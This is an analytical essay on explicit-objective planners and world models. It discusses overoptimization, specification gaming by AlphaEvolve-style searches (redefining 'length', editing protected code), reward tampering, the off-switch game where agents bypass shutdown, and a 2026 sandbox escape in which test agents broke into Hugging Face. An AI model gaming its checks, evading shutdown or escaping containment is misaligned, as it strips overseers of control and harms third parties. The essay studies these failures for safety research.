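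The theorem does not show that the agent searches through plans or that it stores its objective in any one place. It also assumes that the agent responds properly to the goals it receives. A robot that puts the bowl on the cabinet when asked for the plate does not meet that condition, however often it succeeds at its usual tasks.

### The bet against language models

The strongest general agents of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are language models trained end to end. They take a written task but have no separately built world model, planner or cost function. No agent built around an explicit cost function can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks. This gap is the clearest evidence that separating the objective reduces performance in practice, but it doesn't measure by how much, because companies have invested far more in language models, which could also learn from an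 enormous supply of text.

LeCun left Meta to pursue the other approach. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, launched in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. The plan on AMI Labs' website, with learned world models and planning within safety guardrails, is close to LeCun's 2022 proposal. The company is targeting industrial process control, robotics, healthcare and other areas where it considers reliability and control especially important.

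The bet rests on LeCun's argument, reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Fortune reports that LeCun has also called systems that manipulate language "completely helpless" in the physical world. That is an overstatement in 2026, since many of the robot policies above began as vision-language models and can fold towels or pack toys. A milder version of the claim has better support. The untrained vision-language model in *DreamPlan* scored only 0.33, and learning from a world model's predictions nearly doubled its score.

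Song and colleagues' results support another part of the bet, that planners work better when they predict representations rather than images. But the predictor in LaLa-World is a small language model, Qwen3.5, which the researchers retrained to predict latent vectors, so world models and language models may end up combined in the same systems. An operator could still edit such a system's objective only if the system kept a separate cost function and used it to choose actions.

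AMI Labs has not yet shown that its approach works commercially. In June, Tech Times described preprints from LeCun's circle as evidence that models of this kind are still brittle. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported that the leading world-model companies, including AMI Labs, were still saying almost nothing about their products, perhaps to keep information from competitors.

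## Does harder search on an explicit objective give what was asked?

Harder search gives what was asked up to a point. A longer search finds plans with better scores, but a score is only an estimate, and the best-scoring plan is often one whose score is too high. Past some amount of search, the chosen plans can get worse while their scores keep improving.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose a planner compares plans that all have a true value of 0. Its scores contain random, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the planner picks the plan with the highest score, it picks the one with the largest error. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the largest error averages about 1.5 for 10 plans and about 2.5 for 100. For 1,000 plans, it averages about 3.2. The planner therefore predicts a high value for its chosen plan, but the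 true value is still 0. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect.

The search does no harm in this case, because any other plan would have been just as good. It helps if the true values also vary. If they vary as much as the errors do, about half of the highest-scoring plan's score reflects its true value. With 100 plans, the highest-scoring one then has a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. With 1,000 plans, the score rises to about 4.6 and the true value to about 2.3.

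A longer search can make the result worse only if some plans have much larger scoring errors than others. Suppose the planner scores nearly all plans exactly, and their true values have a standard deviation of 1. One plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and scores 6, though its true value is 0.

| Plans compared | Chance that a flawed plan wins | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
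| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the standard correction, which is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move uncertain estimates further. This can change which plan ranks first only if some estimates are more uncertain than others, and the planner needs a measure of each estimate's uncertainty to apply it. Learned world models often don't provide one.

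### More planning, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the problem in planners that use a learned world model. An adversarial example is an input optimized until a network gives a confident wrong answer. By analogy, they call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when the agent carries it out.

They ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search, not just the last. On a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door into another room. With DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, success over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds, the standard number, and to 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost rose after round 11.

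They ran the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In the table, CEM is the cross-entropy method and MPPI is model predictive path integral control, another widely used planner that samples many action sequences.

| Task | World model and planner | Problems solved after some round that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM with MPPI | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall | DINO-WM with CEM | 64 of 122 (52%) |
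| Reacher | LeWM with CEM | 64 of 137 (47%) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM with MPPI | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Cube | LeWM with MPPI | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| Cube | LeWM with CEM | 25 of 152 (16%) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM with CEM | 15 of 104 (14%) |
| Push-T | LeWM with CEM | 15 of 178 (8%) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM with CEM | 12 of 165 (7%) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM with MPPI | 13 of 185 (7%) |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM with CEM | 3 of 48 (6%) |
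| Push-T | DINO-WM with CEM | 0 of 46 (0%) |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM with CEM | 0 of 50 (0%) |

Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM had the worst results on Wall and lost nothing on Push-T or PointMaze, so a good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on another.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide the losses from harder search because the agent can replan. The standard Wall test also stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans start to deteriorate. Under those conditions, DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method succeeded 88% of the time by its second plan.

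Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The world model learned both rates, so it underestimated how far an action changes the position, and the search found plans with oversized actions that exploited this error. Training the model further on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. The model's prediction error on held-out data had looked normal, so a developer checking only that number would have missed the fault.

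This fault was an accident, but *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberately tampering with a planner's world model can redirect the planner without changing its goal or cost function.

### Can the model spot its own bad plans?

The obvious safeguard is to have the planner flag suspicious plans. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for doing this on problems the search had solved in an earlier round. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

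The predicted cost scored 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Measures of how unusual the predicted states looked did little better, reaching at most 63%. The search had selected plans whose predicted final states resembled the goal, so the model predicted ordinary final states even for the plans that failed. Scores based on the actions themselves reached 63% on Wall, where many adversarial plans contain unusually large actions, and 56% on Cube, where few do.

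### Reading the actions back

Their repair, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan agrees with its own prediction. The world models in the study predict one state for every block of five actions. A small additional network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates what the five actions between them add up to. The planner then penalizes any mismatch with the actions in the plan:

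new cost = predicted cost + λ × mismatch

The program recalculates the weight λ in every round so that the two terms stay on comparable scales.

Suppose the first five actions of a plan add up to a move of 10 units to the right, but the predicted states look like the result of a 6-unit move. The squared mismatch is (10 − 6)² = 16. If the actions also added up to 6, the mismatch would be 0. The network estimates the sum because the separate actions can't be worked out from the states. For example, moving 4 units and then 2 ends in the same place as moving 2 and then 4.

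The check must penalize bad plans more than good ones, by enough to outweigh the advantage that the world model's errors give them, but it doesn't have to identify bad plans with certainty. A bad plan will still pass if the model's error is consistent with the planned actions.

The check raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. The largest gain was for JEPA-WM with MPPI, from 56% to 94%. The smallest were for JEPA-WM with the cross-entropy method (71% to 75%) and for the Reacher task (37% to 41%), where the effects of actions on the state don't simply add up. All seven unreliable combinations improved, and five of the gains were statistically significant. Planning took at most 3.1% longer in the two cases with reported times.

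None of the six sounder combinations improved significantly, and JEPA-WM's success rate on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%. An engineer should therefore run the round-by-round test on about 50 problems first, and add the check only if the planner loses many of them.

### Other remedies

The next table compares the check with alternatives that Tian and colleagues tried. It gives the success rate of the cross-entropy method's final plan, without replanning.

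| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| Limiting actions to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalizing disagreement among five world models | 61% | not reported | not reported |
| Reading back each action separately | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
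| Correcting the training data | 82% | not applicable | not applicable |

Limits on actions help against plans with oversized actions, but on Cube only 3% of actions were out of range. The adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Early stopping requires someone to find the right round by carrying out plans on separate problems, since the predicted cost doesn't show when to stop. It also gives up anything a longer search could have found.

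An ensemble, a group of separately trained models, can be used to estimate which predictions are uncertain, because when the models disagree, at least one must be wrong. But models trained on the same mislabelled positions may well agree on the same error, which would explain why the ensemble did worse than the check on Wall.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer as a milder alternative to maximizing. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people usually do, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q rather than always taking the best.

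A quantilizer limits the damage from a bad score because it can choose any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If harm is never negative, its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

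In the earlier example, where one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw, a quantilizer with q = 10% picks a flawed plan 1% of the time, and its choice is worth 1.7 on average. With q = 1%, it picks a flawed plan 10% of the time, but its choice is worth 2.4 on average. With q = 0.1%, it picks only flawed plans. The designer still has to choose q well, much like choosing when to stop a search, but once q is fixed, adding computing power doesn't make the results worse.

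*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilizers, which were trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction of demonstrations, with imitating all the demonstrations and with maximizing the score. Each of the three tasks had a deliberately flawed score. For example, a simulated hopping robot was meant to move forward but earned points for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks.

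Carey also shows that the guarantee holds if the score can overrate actions but can't underrate them by more than a fixed amount. If the score can greatly underrate actions, imitation or maximizing offers a better guarantee.

Tian and colleagues did not test quantilizers. A latent planner would need a base distribution of plans that we have reason to trust, and the random movements it starts from don't provide one. In its first round, LeWM's planner keeps the best 30 of 300 samples, so picking one of those at random would be roughly a quantilizer with q = 10%. But each later round narrows the search again, and after 30 rounds the bound relative to the original distribution is no longer useful.

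### Learned reward models

Language model developers ran into the same problem earlier. They often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then use its score as the objective. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program returns the one with the highest predicted reward, much as a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of the people. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the researchers optimized against these while tracking the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

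R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the model's usual ones. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.) The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

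Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because Gao and colleagues prove that if the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, true reward rises on average with predicted reward. Something like the flawed plans in the earlier table must be involved. Larger reward models and more training data generally raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

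Some training methods adjust a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for these methods, so over-optimization cannot be a side effect of making the objective a separate component.

More preference data makes a harder search safe, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They found that the highest achievable gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

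Several 2026 papers change how the program selects the answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes answers unfamiliar to the reward model, and its results kept improving as n grew. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a variant of best-of-n eliminates the problem when success means winning pairwise comparisons. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tests a rule for deciding how many answers to draw. Penalizing unfamiliar answers differs from using novelty scores, which failed on Wall, because a reward model scores an answer that already exists, whereas the novelty scores were applied to a predicted future that was itself wrong.

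### Flaws in scoring code

A score can mislead even when it involves no learned model. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write variations of a program, runs each one, and keeps those that score best according to code the user supplies. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several, so hard search on an explicit objective can work very well. But they also found that the quality of the results depended strongly on the choice of scoring code.

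*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran over 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. The system frequently found ways to score well without solving the problem. One program defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A second AI agent checked each experiment's setup for known loopholes. This helped, but one user still reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

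Closing a loophole can also conflict with guiding the search. One participant wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search no guidance, so the team discussed crediting partial solutions and heavily penalizing missed edges. The participant pointed out that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them.

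*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which stored data a language model should discard to save memory. One high-scoring program made no selection. The scoring code had never checked whether the data the program kept fitted the memory limit. A later program altered code that comments in the file marked as protected. The search software did not enforce these markers, and the standard prompt did not mention them.

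Because this kind of objective is ordinary code, a programmer can find the missing check and add it, which is much harder with a flaw in a learned reward model. But someone has to notice the cheat first, and until then its inflated score can lead the search to derive most later programs from it. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore has a second agent read each program that passes the scoring, and does not create variations of suspected cheats. The search then favours programs that pass both tests, including any cheats the second agent misses.

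## Does an explicit objective make an agent safer?

An explicit objective can make an agent's decisions easier to check and correct, but the objective itself may still be unsafe. A planner works towards a harmful goal as readily as a harmless one. Safety therefore depends largely on what people write in the cost function, and on whether they can still change it once the agent is capable enough to interfere.

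### Controllable by design

LeCun makes the boldest safety claim for these designs. In his 2024 slides, he calls for systems that are safe and controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning", and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a 2025 talk with the same message. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good behaviour, makes bad behaviour less likely but does not rule it out, as the cheating rates of language models show.

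A planner like LeCun's can choose actions only by minimizing a cost function that includes the guardrails. The guardrails apply at every level of planning. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, they would cover the choice of airline, the taxi to the airport and the walk down to the street. The planner can also prepare for the worst predicted outcome instead of the average one.

The design also makes actions traceable. Each decision can leave a record of the plans considered, their predicted outcomes and the cost of each. If a robot arm hits the vase, an engineer can see whether the world model predicted a safe distance or whether it predicted the collision and the guardrail's weight was too small. The first fault calls for better data, the second for a larger number in the settings. A separate program could also inspect each plan and block it before the agent acts. A language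 model agent may write down its reasoning, but nothing guarantees that its actions follow from what it wrote. (A planner loses this advantage when it acts through a fast policy, or when nobody can interpret its latent predictions.)

LeCun's argument that language models can't be controlled is weaker. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.001 and 1,000 tokens, that is 37%. But the formula holds only if a model can never recover from an error, and current models do long programming jobs by testing and correcting their own work.

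### What should the cost function contain?

The case for safety depends on engineers knowing which terms to put in the cost function. They know this for a robot arm that has to avoid a vase, but nobody has yet written a cost function for an agent with general abilities that gives strong reason to expect safe behaviour.

Some of the terms that LeCun suggested in 2022 for an agent's objective could make the agent less safe. They include equivalents of hunger (a low battery), pain (damage) and curiosity. If a capable agent predicts that its owners may not recharge it, a plan that secures its own power supply satisfies its objective better than one that relies on them. The same reasoning applies if they might damage it or leave it with nothing new to explore.

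Removing these terms would not be enough, and the agent may need curiosity to learn. Even an agent whose only task is to design a better solar cell benefits from more money, more computers and freedom from interruption. This tendency of very different goals to favour the same means is called instrumental convergence.

LeCun also suggests adding empathy terms to the cost function, so that seeing people happy lowers the cost and seeing them in pain raises it. Engineers might ask people to rate video clips for joy, praise and pain, train a network on the ratings, and add the frozen network to the cost function. That network could give an excellent score to a ward of people on permanent opiate drips who keep thanking the agent. The raters would never have seen such a scene, so the network's score would be extrapolated from the clips they did rate.

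The agent's search looks for whatever scores best, so the agent would not need to come across such a scene by accident. It might find that videos with certain odd textures fool the frozen network. The search could also exploit errors in the critic, which estimates long-term costs. An agent that can invent new technology can consider plans unlike anything in the critic's training, and the plans whose costs the critic underestimates most will look best. Searching harder made simple planners worse in the same way, but the consequences could be much more serious with an agent this capable.

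There are several possible replies:

- People also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and many of them are good colleagues. But they have kindness and a sense of fairness as well, which are the parts that nobody knows how to write down.
- The scoring network could read the world model's latent variables instead of pixels, which might make it harder to fool. But people would then have to label representations they may not understand, and these could change as the world model learned.
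- A penalty for unfamiliar plans would block many exploits. It would also block much of the research and invention that people want from such an agent.
- LeCun's paper is an early sketch, and every part of it needs more work. However, a faulty perception module gives a clumsy robot, while a faulty cost function can give a competent agent with the wrong aims. It would be risky to leave the cost function until last.

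The objection is weaker for narrow systems, such as those AMI Labs plans for industrial process control, where engineers can often measure the quantities they need to limit, like temperature or pressure.

### The coffee robot

LeCun has long argued that a machine will not resist being switched off unless someone builds in a drive to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a reply by its co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a machine built only to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off.

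Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.99. If it can disable the switch without losing points, doing so raises its expected score to 1, so disabling the switch is the best policy even if the robot has no survival drive. But if there is a 0.02-point penalty for disabling the switch, the robot does better to leave it alone.

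*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange from 2019 about this argument. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that no competent engineer would leave safeguard terms out of the objective, and that engineers would keep a way to add new terms if the machine misbehaved in unforeseen ways.

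The first answer works for tasks that end. A planner that looks five steps ahead to place a cup also has little opportunity to scheme. But LeCun's architecture is meant to minimize its intrinsic cost over the long run, and the need to recharge never ends. In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout complains that nobody in the debate addressed the central question of how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, given the environment and the objectives the agent might have. This matters because a penalty of 0.02 points reverses the coffee robot's decision.

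### Immutable or editable?

LeCun's third answer conflicts with the 2022 proposal, in which neither learning nor outside modification can change the intrinsic cost. This protects the guardrails from gradual drift, careless users and the agent itself, but it also prevents engineers from correcting mistakes. If they forgot to include a term for pets, they could not add one later.

One compromise is to make the cost function read-only for the agent and its training program but let authorized people edit it. A capable agent might still influence edits indirectly, by avoiding those people, misleading them or talking them out of a change. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it evaluates the future.

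*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this using a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on special tiles. The table shows the best behaviour for four kinds of agent.

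| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | The rewards it will actually receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Current-reward agent that plans for edits | Its present reward function, knowing that its later actions may follow another | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-reward agent that ignores edits | Its present reward function, as if it will never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
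| Direct learner | What the user really wants, which it has to find out | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |

The two current-reward agents differ only in whether they take future edits into account. Suppose an agent's goal is the red key, worth 1 point. The direct route passes an operator who changes the goal to the blue ball half the time, and a detour loses 0.1 points. The agent that plans for edits expects 0.5 points from the direct route and 0.9 from the detour, so it avoids the operator. The agent that ignores edits expects the full 1 point from the direct route, so it walks past the operator and accepts a new goal if it gets one.

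Simple planners such as DINO-WM and LeWM resemble the agent that ignores edits, which has no reason to protect its goal. They score every prediction with the present goal vector, and their world models do not represent a future change of goal. A planner that uses LeCun's critic might have such a reason. The critic learns from stored experience which costs followed each state, so if high costs tended to follow past edits, it could steer the planner away from situations where people edit its goal.

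The result for agents that ignore edits also depends on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A readable goal may violate this assumption because people react to a goal they can read. An agent might then have a reason to change its goal so that others trust it and cooperate.

Tampering with the input to a reward function is a separate problem. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. One proposed remedy bases rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world, which draw on its whole history, instead of on its latest observation. The car's history would include triggering the bug, so its beliefs would show that it had not arrived. Planners that compare the encoding of a predicted image with that of a goal image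 lack this protection, so a photograph of the goal held in front of the camera could bring their cost close to zero.

### When uncertainty makes an agent accept correction

An agent that plans without considering edits to its goal may still resist being switched off. If its world model predicts that pressing a button will stop the agent before it reaches the goal, a plan that keeps people away from the button scores better than one that doesn't.

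Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a remedy that Russell favours, which is to make the agent uncertain about its objective. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose a plan is worth 10 points to the human if it helps and −10 if it harms, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of helping, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it waits for the human to decide and she is always right, the plan goes ahead only when it helps, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. If she makes the wrong decision with probability m, waiting is worth 6 − 10m, so the robot should still wait as long as m is below 40%.

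| Robot's confidence that the plan helps | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting for a human to decide whether to switch it off, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the off switch. This applies to an ordinary planner, because it treats its cost function as exact. Bypassing the human is sometimes right, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

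A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Later work extends the game to other kinds of human error and belief. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human irrationality. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the robot may know that an alarm is false while the human has only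 heard it ring.

Editing a goal also works differently when the agent is uncertain about its objective. The direct learner in the rocks-and-diamonds world treats the user's correction as evidence, and Everitt and colleagues note that it may ignore a correction it wrongly judges uninformative. It might also seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcibly interrogating the user. They suggest combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns what the user wants but ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process. The user could then turn off the learning and set the objective directly.

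### Removing the goal or governing it

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, argued at a summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals could bias it in dangerous ways, according to an account quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026).

LeCun's architecture already contains something similar, since its world model only predicts. The model becomes part of an agent when engineers connect it to a cost function and a search procedure. A separate predictor could estimate whether another agent's plan would cause harm, and people could use the estimate to block the plan. But someone could also turn the predictor into a planner by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal stated in the question, then carrying out the answers.

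Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, keeps the optimizer and adds a layer above it that decides whether it may pursue a given objective. One example is a coding agent that has to "clean up the repository" and deletes the tests. The proposed layer has four parts:

1. A transform rewrites the objective to account for long-term effects, everyone affected and losses that nobody can undo.
2. An admissibility check looks for problems such as deception or an unaccountable concentration of power.
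3. A controller settles conflicts by revising the objective, choosing a reversible action, asking people or refusing.
4. A revision channel lets people change the layer's rules under agreed procedures.

For the coding agent, the first part should detect that deleting the tests could do lasting damage, and the third could have the agent move them to a temporary folder and ask. But Chang gives no formulas for the layer's assessments and has not tested it. The transform also requires the knowledge missing from LeCun's cost function, because someone has to define which effects and which people count.

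### Who may edit?

Making an agent's objective easy to correct also makes it easy to misuse. In one of Chang's test cases, someone reverses a sign in the objective and turns a search for medicines into a search for harmful substances. In an experiment reported in 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made this kind of change, setting their drug-design software to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons.

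A language model's refusals come from training, and removing them usually takes clever prompting or more training. A planner with a separate cost function avoids only what its guardrails penalize, and anyone who can edit that function can set the guardrails' weights to zero. If a company publishes its world model, other people can attach any cost function to it.

A company that keeps the system on its own servers can give people different permissions. Users might choose the task, while changes to the guardrails require two engineers and are permanently recorded. This limits misuse by outsiders but not by the company. Chang therefore wants the governing layer to reject edits from an authority that wrongdoers have captured, and proposes checking whether the editor is authorized and accountable and whether there are signs of capture. This check would give the system grounds to refuse its operators.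 If the system misjudged them, it would resist a legitimate correction, which is the failure that the off-switch game is meant to prevent.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026), the company had relaxed some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to keep the models off the open internet. The isolation failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

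LeCun regards such incidents as engineering failures. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky" sandboxes. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) similarly calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism.

By contrast, Anthropic judged its own models' conduct in similar break-ins to be misaligned, which implies that the models were at fault as well as the sandbox.

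If LeCun is right that the agents were obedient and the fault lay in an incomplete task and a poor sandbox, an explicit objective alone would not have helped. A planner told to exploit as many vulnerabilities as possible would also have attacked Hugging Face if doing so helped it meet its objective. To prevent this, someone would have had to think beforehand of adding a guardrail against accessing other people's systems.

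If Anthropic is right, something in the models themselves contributed to the break-ins, and nobody could have seen it in the written task. A separate world model and cost function would at least have shown where the decision went wrong. Suppose a planner can't tell whether a target is real or simulated, and a break-in gains 1 point on the task but loses 50 points if the target is real. If the planner puts the chance of a real target at 1%, the expected loss is 0.5 points and it goes ahead. At 10%, the expected loss is 5 points and it stops. An investigator could see whether the planner had underestimated the chance or the penalty was too small. But even a correct cost function would not prevent a break-in if the planner mistook a real target for a simulation.

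LeCun's "exactly" is hard to accept, though. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the open internet, so it did not want them to attack another company, even if the task's wording did not rule that out. An agent that can break out of a test could also change the code that scores it, which would be close to what Everitt and colleagues call reward tampering. Moving the objective into a separate file would not prevent this if the agent could reach the file.

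LeCun is right that better isolation would have prevented much of the damage. Isolation works whatever the agent's objective is and doesn't depend on the agent's predictions. But OpenAI had relied on isolation too, and Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.
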